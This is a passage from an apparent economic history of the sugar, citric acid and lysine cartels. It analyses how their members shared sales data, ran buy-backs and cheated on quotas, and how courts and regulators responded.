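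The agreement came close to a general breakdown only in the South. One Gulf refiner accepted a 42-day contract, which was serious enough that its owner offered to fire his top three executives. The same refiner later used a dummy corporation to pay its customers' storage charges. Colonial gave large buyers a six-cent rebate, and refiners in Tampa gave credit by accepting post-dated cheques. In June 1929 an investigator reported that the Code was "dead in the water" in Texas. That November California and Hawaiian threatened to ask the Institute to suspend the entire Code there so that every refiner could "fight fire with fire". Even in the South, the members tried to limit the damage. They persuaded Savannah not to resign over competition from Hershey by letting refiners match Hershey's terms, provided they told the Institute exactly where they meant to do so.

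### Why the refiners did not start price wars

The refiners let some cheating go unpunished to avoid punishing the innocent. This was possible because they could find out what had happened before they responded. The firms in Green and Porter's model have no way to find this out, so they punish one another even when nobody has cheated.

The refiners also made little use of the evidence on which such models depend. Genesove and Mullin found only four occasions in the notes when members tried to infer cheating from a refiner's share of sales, or discussed making up for a lost share. When Arbuckle's share fell, for example, the members blamed brokers who disliked its strict enforcement of contracts. In 1930 they agreed that Colonial had lost so much business that they had to find a way to let it catch up, but the notes don't record whether they did. In August 1929, American waited until the official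 meeting had ended, then proposed fixed shares that would have reduced every refiner's share except its own. The plan was not adopted.

Brokers help explain the mild response. They earned a commission on every sale, and many of them worked for a single refiner. A broker who stole a customer with a secret discount gained a lot of business relative to his size and cared less than a refiner about the effect on the industry. Refiners therefore couldn't be sure whether a rival had ordered a discount or one of its brokers had given it without permission. A price war would also have been hard to end. A refiner would have had to tell its brokers to ignore the rules one month and obey them the next, even though obeying them meant losing commissions. Refiners had the same trouble with their own staff. One refiner set up a separate department to enforce contracts because it didn't trust its sales department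 to do it.

Matching a rival's secret price cut is a weak deterrent. A refiner can cut its price by a few cents, win a lot of business, and lose only those few cents a bag once its rivals follow. But many of the Institute's rules covered all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to guarantee a price during shipment. Genesove and Mullin think matching could work for these choices. They compare it with "tit for tat", the strategy of copying an opponent's last move, which did well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. A more forgiving version, which treats some violations as mistakes, also did well.

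When refiners matched a rival's terms, they may not have been punishing it. The industry may instead have been settling on new terms, after one refiner found a term that suited it better and the others followed because that was now their best response. Genesove and Mullin see some appeal in this reading, especially where a refiner broke a rule openly. Either way, the refiners didn't defend each rule by threatening a price war, contrary to what many models of collusion suggest. Genesove and Mullin believe the agreement held because refiners would have retaliated massively against large-scale cheating. The evidence for that is thinner, since it comes mainly from the South and consists partly of threats.

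The notes show no refiner using the frequent meetings to bargain its way out of a punishment, and nobody ever suggested meeting less often. In this case, then, the notes don't support the economist Barbara McCutcheon's general argument that frequent meetings can weaken a cartel by letting members talk their way out of punishments.

### Higher margins, then a court order

Although the Institute was lenient, it seems to have raised prices. Genesove and Mullin measure the refiners' margin as the price of 100 pounds of refined sugar minus the cost of the 107.5 pounds of raw sugar needed to make it. Other variable costs came to about 60 cents. The Lerner index is the margin minus these other costs, as a share of the price.

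| Year | Margin over raw sugar (cents per 100 pounds) | Lerner index (percent) | Imported refined sugar (percent of US consumption) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 106 | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| 1926 | 79 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| 1927 | 74 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1928 | 100 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| 1930 | 104 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 1933 | 114 | 9.3 | 14.7 |

The margin rose by 20 to 25 cents compared with the three years before the Institute, and the Lerner index more than doubled. These figures use list prices, which before 1928 overstated what many customers paid. If the Institute reduced secret discounts or left them unchanged, the true rise was at least as large.

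A profit-maximising monopolist has a Lerner index of one divided by the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. For cane sugar before the First World War, the elasticity was about 1.75, so the index would be 57 percent. Genesove and Mullin consider that figure unrealistic for the 1920s, when refiners also had to worry about beet sugar and new competitors. They prefer the 11 percent that American achieved in 1892, when it had 92 percent of the market. By that standard, the Institute got the refiners about three-quarters of the way to a monopoly margin.

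The refiners told the Supreme Court that 1927 and 1928 were abnormal years, and that their net earnings had risen by less than half of one percent from 1925 and 1926 to 1929 and 1930. The margin still rose by about 22 cents between the same periods. Both figures could be correct, because net earnings also depend on overheads and advertising.

It is harder to say how much of the increase the Institute caused. The margin had been just as high in 1924, before secret discounts became common, so the Institute may have mainly restored an old margin. The margin also stayed near a dollar from 1937 to 1940, after the Institute closed. By then, federal law was limiting imports, which may have helped keep the margin up.

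Higher prices attracted sellers the Institute didn't control. Imports of refined sugar, nearly all of it from Cuba, began to rise in 1927 and reached almost 15 percent of consumption in 1933. Coca-Cola, the largest buyer of refined sugar, switched entirely to foreign suppliers. The Sugar Act of 1934 cut imports' share to 11 percent.

Mack's decree of October 1934 let the Institute continue but prohibited 45 of its practices. He thought the refiners could have ended secret discounts simply by publishing the terms of every sale after making it. Other customers would then have demanded the same terms, and a refiner would have had to offer them to everyone or withdraw them. The refiners conceded this but replied that publishing terms after the sale didn't suit an industry that announced price rises before selling.

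The U.S. Supreme Court partly agreed with them in March 1936. It let refiners go on announcing prices in advance and let the Institute pass the announcements on, but it objected to "the steps taken to secure adherence, without deviation" to what a refiner had announced. Mack (1936) amended the decree accordingly in *Order on Mandate* on 19 October, so a refiner no longer had to promise the others that it would stick to its announced price. The decree long outlived the Institute, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Judgment Termination Initiative* (2019) still included it in a list of old judgments open for public comment.

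## The citric acid cartel: monthly reports, Swiss auditors and year-end purchases

The citric acid producers who formed a cartel in 1991 tried to take back what a member gained by cheating, whereas a sugar refiner that broke the Sugar Institute's rules usually confessed, stopped and kept the money. Each month the citric acid producers told one another how much they had sold. A firm that exceeded its quota was supposed to buy product the next year from firms that had fallen below theirs, an arrangement known as a buy-back. The main source on the cartel is the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 December 2001* (2002), which draws on members' statements and on sales tables that one member, Jungbunzlauer, compiled at the time.

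### Five producers and their trade association

Citric acid gives soft drinks and jams a tart taste, and around 1990 detergent makers began using large amounts of it in place of phosphates. According to *Economic Impacts of the Citric Acid Cartel*, buyers regarded one maker's food-grade acid as a perfect substitute for another's. A small discount could therefore win a customer, and a producer could fill its customers' orders with acid bought from a rival, which made buy-backs practical. Between 1985 and 1990 the average European price fell by about 45 percent. Some in the industry blamed a price war by Jungbunzlauer, which had nearly tripled its capacity.

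The American grain processor Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) entered the citric acid business in December 1990 by buying Pfizer's plants. Within weeks its executives had visited the three largest European producers. On 6 March 1991, in a single meeting at a Basel hotel, the four firms agreed on quotas, prices and monthly reports. *The Citric Acid Conspiracy*, a chapter by the economist John Connor, suggests that they agreed so quickly because they were reviving an older cartel. ADM's Barrie Cox, who had come from Pfizer, learned in Basel that Pfizer had been fixing prices in the 1980s.

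ADM proposed basing the quotas on each firm's average sales from 1988 to 1990. The firms first set the quotas in tonnes, but in May 1991 they changed them to shares of all sales by members of the European Citric Acid Manufacturers' Association (ECAMA), a legitimate trade association they all belonged to. Demand grew by at least 9 percent in both 1991 and 1992, so fixed tonnages could soon have put every firm over its quota. The last column of the table converts the shares into tonnes for an imaginary year in which ECAMA members sell 300,000 tonnes.

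| Member | Background | Quota (percent) | Allowance in tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haarmann & Reimer | Subsidiary of Germany's Bayer | 32.0 | 96,000 |
| ADM | American grain processor | 26.3 | 78,900 |
| Jungbunzlauer | Family-owned, run from Vienna and later Basel | 23.0 | 69,000 |
| Hoffmann-La Roche | Swiss drug and vitamin maker | 13.7 | 41,100 |
| Cerestar Bioproducts | Starch company's subsidiary with a plant in Italy | 5.0 | 15,000 |

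Cerestar bought its plant at the end of 1991 and began attending cartel meetings in May 1992. The other four members had already allotted it a 5 percent share, probably without telling it. When the cartel began, its members sold about 70 percent of the world's citric acid.

They also agreed on a list price and ruled out discounts, except of up to 3 percent for their five largest customers. In Europe they raised the price to 2.25 German marks per kilogram in April 1991, 2.70 marks that August and 2.80 marks in June 1992. The price rose by 40 percent in 14 months.

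### From sales report to telephone call

By the seventh of each month, every member reported how many tonnes it had sold in Europe, in North America and in the rest of the world. The reports went to the office of ECAMA's president, who was Roche's head of marketing for vitamins and fine chemicals. He had proposed the system and chaired the cartel's meetings. His secretary compiled the figures and telephoned the members with each firm's sales by region. Only a firm's worldwide total counted towards its quota.

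Jungbunzlauer entered the figures in two tables a year, one for single months and one for the year to date. It listed each firm's sales alongside their percentage difference from the agreed volume. A citric acid producer could therefore look up which rival had gained, whereas a sugar refiner mostly received industry totals.

Four of the firms reported their sales without knowing one another's figures, but Roche added its own after seeing theirs, as Harrington and Skrzypacz point out. This gave Roche an opportunity to cheat. If the other four reported 21,575 tonnes for a month, Roche could report 3,425 tonnes, exactly 13.7 percent of the total, and seem to be on quota even if it had sold 3,700. The other firms would have had to guess the total. There is no evidence that Roche cheated this way.

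In 1994 Roche's representative retired, and Jungbunzlauer's chief executive succeeded him as president of ECAMA and chairman of the cartel. The members then sent their sales reports to the new chairman's secretary, even though ADM and Haarmann & Reimer had been accusing Jungbunzlauer of breaking the price agreement since at least June 1993.

### What the Swiss accountants could see

The European Commission found that nobody independent ever audited the sales figures that cartel members gave one another. Swiss accountants did check a separate set of figures, which the same firms supplied to ECAMA for its official statistics. Harrington and Skrzypacz, however, write that independent Swiss auditors checked the reported sales.

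ECAMA collected monthly sales data from its members and removed anything that could identify a company. The accounting firm Schweizerische Treuhandgesellschaft, Coopers & Lybrand then audited the anonymous figures and reported on them regularly. (It was not the same firm as AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that worked for several other cartels.) The accountants could check whether the figures matched the published total, but they couldn't compare them with company invoices because they didn't know which company each figure came from. Nothing in the Commission's account suggests that the accountants knew about the cartel.

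The Swiss auditors' work helped the cartel check its members' reports. The members added up the sales they had reported to one another and compared the sum with ECAMA's total. If, for example, Haarmann & Reimer had sold 9,000 tonnes in a month and reported that figure to ECAMA but only 8,000 to the cartel, the cartel's sum would have been 1,000 tonnes short. The comparison could reveal that some firm had given false data, but the other members would still have had to work out which one. The Commission, however, thought that the comparison could identify the firm.

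The comparison was weaker before Cerestar joined. ECAMA's total included Cerestar's sales, but Cerestar wasn't reporting to the cartel, so 1,000 missing tonnes might have been Cerestar's. Once all five firms were reporting, the comparison made underreporting harder but still possible, because a firm could have escaped detection by giving the same false figure to both the cartel and ECAMA.

### How a buy-back moves profit

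Connor (1998), in *Archer Daniels Midland*, thought that large American buyers paid about 80 cents a pound in 1994 and 1995, and that an efficient plant's marginal cost might be 60 to 65 cents. The following example rounds these to $1,750 and $1,400 per tonne, a margin of $350.

Suppose the members sell 300,000 tonnes in a year. Firm A has a quota of 32 percent, or 96,000 tonnes, but sells 103,000. Firm B has a quota of 26.3 percent, or 78,900 tonnes, and sells only 71,900. The other firms are exactly on quota. A has earned $2.45 million more than it was supposed to (7,000 tonnes at $350 a tonne), and B has earned $2.45 million less.

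The next year, A buys 7,000 tonnes from B at the cartel price of $1,750 and resells them to its own customers at the same price, earning no profit. These tonnes count towards A's quota of 96,000, so it can make and sell only 89,000 tonnes of its own. B sells its full quota to its customers and another 7,000 tonnes to A, earning the normal margin on all of them.

| Profit in thousands of dollars | Firm A | Firm B |
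|---|---|---|
| Year 1, A oversells and B undersells | 36,050 | 25,165 |
| Year 2, A buys 7,000 tonnes from B | 31,150 | 30,065 |
| Both years | 67,200 | 55,230 |
| Two years exactly on quota | 67,200 | 55,230 |

The buy-back cancels A's gain and B's loss. If A won its extra customers with a discount, it ends up worse off than if it had not cheated. At $1,650 a tonne, the 7,000 extra tonnes earned it only $1.75 million, but the buy-back still costs it $2.45 million. In a speech on international cartels, Griffin (2000), then a senior official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that a firm that gains nothing from extra sales has less reason to cut its price to get them.

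This works only if A cuts its own production by the amount it buys. If A sells the purchased tonnes on top of its quota, it breaks even on the purchase, keeps the first year's gain and is 7,000 tonnes over quota again.

The price of the buy-back matters just as much. A hands over half of its gain if it pays $1,575 a tonne, but none if it pays only B's cost of $1,400, in which case B makes no profit on the 7,000 tonnes. The Commission's account of the real buy-backs gives no price. *The Citric Acid Conspiracy* describes the sales as "at cost", but it also describes firms above their targets selling to firms below them, the reverse of what the Commission found, so it is not very reliable on the price.

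Buy-backs also give a firm a reason to underreport. If A hides one tonne, the reported total falls by a tonne and A's 32 percent allowance falls by 0.32 tonnes, so its reported excess shrinks by 0.68 tonnes. At a margin of $350 a tonne, this saves A $238, or about 14 percent of a tonne's price.

### The 7,000 tonnes of 1991

The 7,000 tonnes in the example come from the cartel's first year. When the members met in Brussels on 14 November 1991, they found that ADM was far below its quota and Haarmann & Reimer was above its own by a similar amount. Jungbunzlauer and Roche were roughly on target. A former ADM representative in the cartel later told the FBI that Haarmann & Reimer needed to buy 7,000 tonnes from ADM by the end of the year. At the margin used in the example, a purchase of that size would have transferred at most about $2.5 million to ADM.

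Haarmann & Reimer, the cartel's largest member, was reluctant to pay. The members discussed the matter again in Germany in January 1992, and it was the main topic of their meeting in Jerusalem that May. The chairman, from Roche, told Haarmann & Reimer that compensation was an essential part of the agreement and that refusing it would destroy the trust on which the cartel depended. He left the two firms to work out the details, and they completed most of the acid purchase in the second half of 1992, about a year after the debt arose. By contrast, the Germans, the largest member of the 1920s steel pact, had threatened to leave and got their fines reduced.

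ADM calculated that it sold Haarmann & Reimer almost 7,200 tonnes in compensation between 1992 and 1995, only slightly more than the debt from 1991 alone. But over the whole period ADM had the largest shortfall and Haarmann & Reimer the largest surplus. The members evidently let some later overselling pass, and the Commission accepted that they haggled over the volumes and did not compensate for every tonne. Haarmann & Reimer argued that its purchases were insignificant, at less than 2 percent of its average annual sales. That is about right if one spreads the purchases over three years, but together they equal more than 4 percent of a single year's sales, which were probably around 165,000 tonnes.

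Haarmann & Reimer made a smaller purchase from Cerestar, buying 828 tonnes of citric acid and a related salt in 1994 and 1995. Cerestar also sent Jungbunzlauer 900 tonnes, but Jungbunzlauer kept only 96 and rejected the rest, saying the quality was poor. A firm that has to buy a rival's product can evidently object to its quality, even in a market where customers see no difference between producers.

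Jungbunzlauer denied that a compensation system had ever existed. It said that the firms had agreed in Basel only to report their sales, and in Jerusalem only that those furthest from their quotas should make their own arrangements. The Commission rejected this because the Jerusalem meeting had concluded that the firms concerned should seek such arrangements. It cited as confirmation that Haarmann & Reimer had known as early as November 1991 that it had to buy 7,000 tonnes from ADM. The purchases are consistent with both accounts, which differ on whether a fixed rule required them or two firms negotiated them case by case. The months of argument suggest that the firms negotiated a good deal in practice.

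### Correcting course before December

The members had hoped to avoid buy-backs entirely. The monthly figures were partly meant to let a firm see early that it was off target and adjust its sales before the end of the year. Griffin describes this as normal practice in such cartels.

Suppose Firm B, whose allowance averages 6,575 tonnes a month, is 3,000 tonnes behind at the end of June. It can catch up by selling an extra 500 tonnes a month, about 8 percent more, while the firms that are ahead quote less eagerly for new orders. If nobody notices the shortfall until the end of November, B has to sell 46 percent more than usual in December. It could hardly do that without cutting its price, which would defeat the purpose of the cartel.

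Adjusting its sales costs the firm that is ahead about as much as a buy-back would, since it gives up the same sales. But no product changes hands, so there is no price to negotiate and no shipment to reject. Adjusting also leaves no invoice between competitors, although an invoice might not have looked suspicious, because citric acid producers often sold to one another for ordinary reasons.

In 1991 the correction came too late because the members didn't have enough data to judge the year until their November meeting, when less than seven weeks remained. They were annoyed, because they had agreed not to let imbalances between sales and quotas build up. In November 1992 they compared sales with quotas again and decided that the differences were too small to need compensation.

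According to the Commission, some firms were more than 3 percent off their quotas in the first year, but none were after that. Monthly correction is a plausible reason for the improvement, though Haarmann & Reimer may also have become more careful after having to buy 7,000 tonnes. But the percentages come from Jungbunzlauer's tables, which record what the firms told one another by telephone, so a firm that oversold and underreported would appear to have kept to its quota. The comparison with ECAMA's total makes large lies unlikely, but it doesn't prove that everyone stayed within 3 percent.

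### Chinese imports and the end of the cartel

While the members kept to their shares, they lost customers to Chinese producers. These producers, who numbered about 120 in 1994, had tripled their output in four years and sold most of it abroad for less than the cartel charged. The cartel's price increases had attracted them. Chinese imports more than doubled between 1991 and 1992, reaching 14 percent of sales in the European Community, and rose to almost 24 percent by 1994. The cartel's share of the world market fell from about 70 percent to 52 percent.

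None of this appeared as a breach of quota, because the quotas were shares of the sales by ECAMA's members. All five firms could lose a quarter of their customers to Chinese producers and still be on target. If one member gave discounts and the rest matched them, the price would fall but the shares would stay the same. The monthly reports could show that a member was taking business from the others, but not that the agreed price was collapsing.

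At a meeting in Ireland in June 1993, ADM and Haarmann & Reimer accused Jungbunzlauer of selling below the list price to customers who weren't entitled to a discount. The members decided that their sales managers should meet separately to go through the exceptions. Jungbunzlauer later told the Commission that by mid-1994 it was openly charging less than the agreed prices. ADM may also have undercut the cartel. According to an expert report it submitted in its defence, the great majority of its European sales were below the cartel's floor price. ADM had an interest in making the cartel look ineffective, but it seems unlikely to have invented evidence of its own cheating.

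From January 1994 the members also cut prices for customers who had switched to Chinese suppliers. They put these customers on a "Serbia List" and assigned each one to a member, which could offer whatever price was needed to win it back. This must have made cheating harder to recognise, since a low price could be a breach of the agreement or part of the plan. ADM and Jungbunzlauer also travelled to China to threaten producers with an anti-dumping complaint, but the threat had no noticeable effect on prices.

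By early 1995 European prices were falling, and the other members accused Jungbunzlauer of ignoring the agreed prices almost completely. Roche, ADM and Haarmann & Reimer discussed continuing the cartel without it. On 22 May, at an unplanned meeting in Vitznau, Switzerland, they told Jungbunzlauer's chief executive that the agreement was over unless the company repaired the damage. In June the FBI searched ADM's offices, and the remaining contacts ended. The firms had kept exchanging monthly sales figures until May, even though the agreed prices that the reports were meant to protect had already broken down. Members of the Sugar Institute, by contrast, stopped sharing sales figures while their price agreement was still working.

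The members disputed how much the cartel had raised prices. They argued that prices had been unusually low in 1990, that new demand from detergent makers would have raised them anyway, and that prices never returned to their mid-1980s level. The Commission replied that these factors could not fully explain a 40 percent rise in 14 months, but it didn't estimate how much of the rise was due to the cartel. In a 1998 paper, Connor estimated that the cartel raised US prices by 21 to 40 percent. He based this partly on the size of Bayer's fine and partly on a rough guess at production costs, so the range is approximate.

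In the United States, the five firms pleaded guilty and paid fines of about $105 million. The European Commission fined them €135.22 million in 2001, including €39.69 million for ADM and €17.64 million for Jungbunzlauer, which both lost their appeals in 2006 (BakeryandSnacks, *European Court upholds fines for citric acid cartel*, 2006). By the time of the FBI search, ADM had also been running a similar scheme with lysine makers for about three years.

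## The lysine cartel: quotas, scorecards and understated sales

ADM and four Asian lysine producers fixed prices for more than a year before they agreed on how much each firm could sell. Their agreement raised the American price to $0.98 a pound in late 1992, but the price had fallen to $0.68 by March 1993. In late 1993 most of the firms settled on quotas, and in January 1994 they began reporting their sales every month. The price didn't collapse again before the FBI raids of June 1995. Harrington takes this as evidence that a cartel needs to agree on quantities as well as prices.

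### A price agreement without quotas

Pigs and poultry need lysine in their feed. They can get it from soybean meal or from cereals with added lysine, so lysine makers can charge more when soybeans are expensive. Until 1991 the only producers were Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko of Japan and Sewon of Korea. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 June 2000* (2001), the main source on the cartel, the three had been fixing prices since at least 1990. ADM then built a plant that roughly doubled the world's capacity, and a second Korean firm, Cheil, also entered the market. ADM sold cheaply until it had about a third of world sales, then approached its rivals about a cartel.

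On 23 June 1992, ADM, Ajinomoto and Kyowa met in Mexico City. According to *United States v. Andreas*, a federal appeals court's 2000 opinion, the price agreements "came easily". The price was then about $0.70 a pound, and the firms aimed to raise it to $1.05 by October and up to $1.20 by December. Quotas were harder to agree on because ADM wanted to match Ajinomoto, the largest producer, within a few years, and the two Korean firms later asked for more than the others would give them.

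Sources differ on when the firms agreed on quotas, partly because several quota tables survive from 1992. The Commission's decision shows that these were proposals. By August 1992 the Asian firms had accepted ADM's demand for 48,000 tonnes a year, but they hadn't settled their own quotas. The Commission counted this as an agreement on quantities and dated ADM's part in it from July 1992. ADM and Ajinomoto agreed on the first quotas for all five firms at a meeting in Irvine, California, on 25 October 1993. Kyowa and Sewon accepted them in Tokyo on 8 December, and Cheil did so in Hawaii on 10 March 1994. The American criminal charge, an *Information*, also puts price fixing first, from June 1992, and the allocation of sales "later during that time period".

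The collapse of early 1993 may have had causes other than the lack of quotas. The other producers lost contact with ADM in November 1992, after the FBI searched its offices, while ADM was offering very low prices. The European Commission concluded that ADM also cut its price in the first half of 1993 to force the others to accept quotas. If so, ADM was openly bargaining for a larger share, and better sales reports would not have prevented the price war. ADM rejected the Commission's conclusion and said it needed low prices to reach its target of half the market within five years.

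The price also recovered before the quotas took effect. In June 1993 the firms set a European price of 3.20 German marks per kilogram, and by 8 December customers were paying about 5 marks. The firms had agreed in October to reduce supply, but floods on the Mississippi had destroyed the American soybean crop that summer. Ajinomoto also cited cheaper cereals in Europe, which gave feed makers a reason to use more cereal and add lysine to it.

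Quotas therefore better explain why the price stayed high than why it rose. By the Commission's figures, lysine cost about $1.20 a pound in the United States in March 1995, fifteen months after the Tokyo meeting. European prices in the winter of 1992–93 also suggest that limits on volume mattered. In November 1992 Sewon agreed to sell no more than 6,000 tonnes a year in Europe, after Ajinomoto's European joint venture, Eurolysine, threatened it with an anti-dumping complaint. In February 1993 the Asian firms noted that the European price had held because Ajinomoto and Sewon were restricting their sales. The price fell only when ADM cut its own that spring.

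ADM later submitted an economic analysis concluding that only the meetings of December 1993 and March 1994, at which the other firms accepted their quotas, had a significant effect on European prices. But ADM was trying to show that the cartel had done little harm, and the Commission did not accept its economic evidence. Monthly reporting also began at almost the same time as the quotas, so the price record can't be used to separate their effects.

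### Dividing the market by territory or by tonnage

Ajinomoto and Kyowa wanted each producer to sell as much as possible in its own region while the others held back there. Cheating would have been fairly easy to notice, since a large delivery from abroad would have broken the rule. But Ajinomoto's Eurolysine had the only lysine plants in Western Europe, so Ajinomoto would have gained at the expense of firms that relied on exports. Sewon proposed basing each firm's share on the previous year's sales. Harrington points out that this would encourage firms to overproduce, because every extra tonne sold in one year would raise the next year's quota.

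ADM preferred worldwide quotas. ADM executive Terrance Wilson also argued against permanently assigning customers to producers, because buyers would become suspicious if other suppliers refused to serve them. The firms eventually agreed on worldwide quotas and broke them down by region.

To support its demand for a large quota, ADM let its rivals inspect its plant in Decatur, Illinois. Harrington calls this unprecedented. One visitor, from Ajinomoto, tried to take a sample of the microbe that made the lysine. The visitors could see how much ADM was able to produce, but the firms would still have to rely on one another's word for how much they sold.

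At the Irvine meeting, the executives wrote each firm's 1993 sales on an easel board and estimated that the market would grow by 14,000 tonnes in 1994. They allotted 2,000 tonnes of this growth each to Kyowa, Sewon and Cheil, and split the remaining 8,000 equally between ADM and Ajinomoto. According to Griffin, an ADM executive threatened to retaliate if the others refused the plan.

The table compares two of the failed 1992 proposals with the 1994 quotas. ADM was to receive part of any growth in 1994 on top of its 67,000 tonnes.

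| Producer | Mexico City proposal for 1992 (tonnes) | Sewon's proposal, August 1992 (tonnes) | Quota for 1994 (tonnes) | Agreed share for 1994 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajinomoto | 66,000 | 64,800 | 84,000 | 33 |
| ADM | 48,000 | 48,000 | 67,000 | 27 |
| Kyowa | 34,000 | 33,600 | 46,000 | 19 |
| Sewon | 18,000 | 26,600 | 34,000 or 37,000 | 14 |
| Cheil | 6,000 | 12,000 | 17,000 | 7 |

### Mimoto's scorecards

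From January 1994, the firms had to report their sales by region to Ajinomoto within 15 days of the end of each month. Kanji Mimoto, an Ajinomoto executive, entered the figures in a spreadsheet and made scorecards showing each firm's sales for the month and the year to date alongside its annual quota. The firms reviewed the scorecards at meetings held about once a quarter. To disguise these meetings, they set up an amino acid working group within the European feed additives association and sent the association false agendas.

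The lysine producers also agreed on year-end buy-backs like those in the citric acid cartel. Mimoto testified that a company that had sold more than its allocation "must buy lysine from the behind-schedule company". When ADM fell behind during the year, the other producers slowed their sales so that it could catch up. Harrington and Skrzypacz later named a strategy in their model of buy-back schemes after the lysine cartel.

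The FBI filmed Wilson explaining the point of this to the other producers in Hawaii. In the transcript, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cartel Meeting in Maui, Hawaii*, he began "If we're gonna trust each other" and said that ADM would charge the agreed price if he was assured of selling 67,000 tonnes by the end of the year. "I frankly don't care what you sell it for," he told the others. His colleague Mark Whitacre added that any discount would be the other producers' loss.

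Wilson argued that a firm sure of its volume has no reason to cut its price, even if it suspects its rivals of doing so. But he still had to trust his rivals' sales reports. If a rival had taken 5,000 tonnes of ADM's business and hidden the sales, ADM would have missed its target, but the scorecard would not have shown that any firm owed it a purchase.

The scorecards also didn't cover prices. Sewon complained that Eurolysine accepted large orders at the old price just before announcing an increase. Eurolysine could do this without exceeding its quota, leaving its rivals with customers who had already bought what they needed.

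### Sewon's refusal

Ajinomoto demanded a year-end purchase of lysine under the scheme, but the European Commission records none. In May 1994 Ajinomoto told Sewon that it was selling too much for a quota of 34,000 tonnes and would have to buy an amount equal to the excess from the other cartel members at the end of the year. Sewon replied that its quota was 37,000 tonnes. In August it demanded 50,000 tonnes for 1995 because it was expanding its capacity.

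The others tried threats first. At a meeting in Zurich in October, ADM said it could push the price down to $1.30 per kilogram, when Sewon had budgeted for $2.20. It also threatened to sell 5,000 tonnes a year in Korea instead of 1,000. Kyowa suggested buying Sewon and asked who its second-largest shareholder was. In December Ajinomoto instead offered Sewon a quota of 40,000 tonnes and said it would buy another 6,000 tonnes from Sewon to sell under its own brand. Sewon turned this down too.

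Sewon stopped reporting its sales in early 1995, and by April the other cartel members were estimating them. They had told Sewon in Zurich that there was no point in discussing prices without quotas, but they went on fixing prices with it. The agreed European price fell from 4.90 marks per kilogram in January to a minimum of 4.25 in late April. The weak dollar contributed to the fall by making it profitable for traders to import lysine from the United States, and Sewon's extra sales may have contributed too.

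### The audit that the firms never agreed on

In May 1993 ADM told Ajinomoto that it reported its citric acid sales to a trade association every month and that Swiss accountants audited the figures every year. ADM suggested that the lysine producers report to Ajinomoto in a similar way. ADM's description made the citric acid system sound stricter than it was, because the accountants never checked the cartel's own reports.

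The decision describes months of argument about an audit of lysine sales, but no audit. Sewon wanted one because it doubted the 1992 sales figures that Ajinomoto and Kyowa used to justify their quotas. In December 1993 it agreed to accept a quota of 34,000 tonnes if the two firms allowed an audit of those figures, and 37,000 if they did not. In March 1994 the producers also discussed having their monthly reports verified, but did not decide whether to do so.

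Five days later, the Japanese firms proposed that each company use its own accountants. Sewon wanted a single accounting firm to examine all the companies. By May, ADM, Ajinomoto and Kyowa were refusing to admit any accountants but their own. Sewon had good reason to object, since an accounting firm might be reluctant to expose a long-standing client to its competitors.

Some accounts of the lysine cartel mention its "auditor". Griffin uses the word for the member that collects the sales reports and draws up the scorecards. Here it was Ajinomoto, which only compiled the numbers the others sent. Like Roche in the citric acid cartel, it could see its rivals' figures before completing its own.

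### What two members said they hid

Ajinomoto seems to have hidden some of its sales. Harrington quotes James Lieber, who wrote in a book that a memo from January 1994 revealed Ajinomoto had "parked" 3,500 tons of lysine, about 4 percent of its quota, out of the auditors' reach. Another line of the memo read "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business". Ajinomoto had a plant in Thailand, so it may have planned to disguise sales as transfers within the company.

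The memo doesn't prove that auditors were at work. The firms were still arguing about an audit that January, and Ajinomoto may have been preparing for one. The memo probably concerned current sales, since hiding lysine would have helped Ajinomoto stay within its quota. It would not have helped in the audit Sewon wanted, which was meant to show whether Ajinomoto had exaggerated its past sales.

Cheil told the European Commission that it understated its sales whenever it reported them. It said it had reported selling 8,951 tonnes in Europe in 1994 but had sold 9,689, so it left out 738 tonnes, or 7.6 percent of its actual European sales. ADM said it too had been "lying and dissembling" to the other producers about its prices, sales and proposed quotas, but the Commission's decision gives no figures for this.

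Both firms were trying to reduce their fines. The Commission could treat it as a mitigating circumstance if a firm had not carried out the agreement, and a firm lost nothing by admitting that it had deceived the other conspirators. But Cheil gave exact figures, which the Commission did not dispute. Cheil also had a motive to lie to the cartel at the time, because it had already decided to expand its capacity to 40,000 tonnes when it accepted a quota of 17,000. The 1994 example is probably true. The claim that Cheil understated its sales every time is less certain, because the decision supports it with only that example.

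The Commission replied that it made no legal difference whether the reports were true, because the firms had carried out their agreement to exchange information as soon as they sent in figures. It added that the reports had looked acceptable when compared with each producer's own data on the total market. That comparison could not have exposed Cheil, because its 738 tonnes were too small a share of the market. In September 1994 the firms were arguing over whether to sell 80,000 or 91,400 tonnes in Europe that year, and 738 tonnes was less than 1 percent of either figure.

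### "Right on target"

In January 1995 the producers held another filmed meeting, in Atlanta, and compared their 1994 sales with their quotas. According to Griffin, they found that volumes were "right on target". Lieber's book quotes a participant as seeing just "a very small difference" between quotas and sales. The producers concluded that they could maintain the price.

They were comparing quotas with reported sales, so a firm that hid its overselling would also have looked on target, as in the citric acid cartel. If Cheil understated its sales everywhere by the same proportion as in Europe, reported sales of 17,000 tonnes would have meant real sales of about 18,400. If the others had sold exactly their quotas, with Sewon's at 37,000 tonnes, Cheil's true share would have been 7.3 percent instead of 6.8, and both round to the 7 percent the firms had agreed.

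Using what it called actual sales, the Commission found that the firms' shares of the world market in 1994 were almost identical to the agreed ones. This makes very large lies about sales unlikely. It also casts doubt on ADM's claim that it substantially exceeded its quota every year. But market shares wouldn't reveal lies as small as Cheil's, or overselling by every firm in the same proportion.

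At least some of the reports were probably honest. In May 1994 Sewon reported sales above the quota that Ajinomoto said Sewon had accepted. A firm has little reason to invent sales that could oblige it to buy product from its rivals. When Sewon later wanted to sell much more, it said so openly and then stopped reporting, much as the large sugar refiners had withheld their sales figures. Harrington thinks the producers took the reports seriously because they believed there were limits to how far anyone could misreport. The deceptions whose size is known were between 4 and 8 percent of a firm's quota or regional sales, which is consistent with that view.

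### The informant and the penalties

Whitacre, the president of ADM's bioproducts division, began working as an FBI informant on 4 November 1992, before the firms had quotas or scorecards. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *United States v. Andreas* (1998), he received immunity that December and recorded his colleagues and competitors for two and a half years. He had also stolen about $10 million from ADM, some of it while cooperating, and he lost his immunity when the theft came out.

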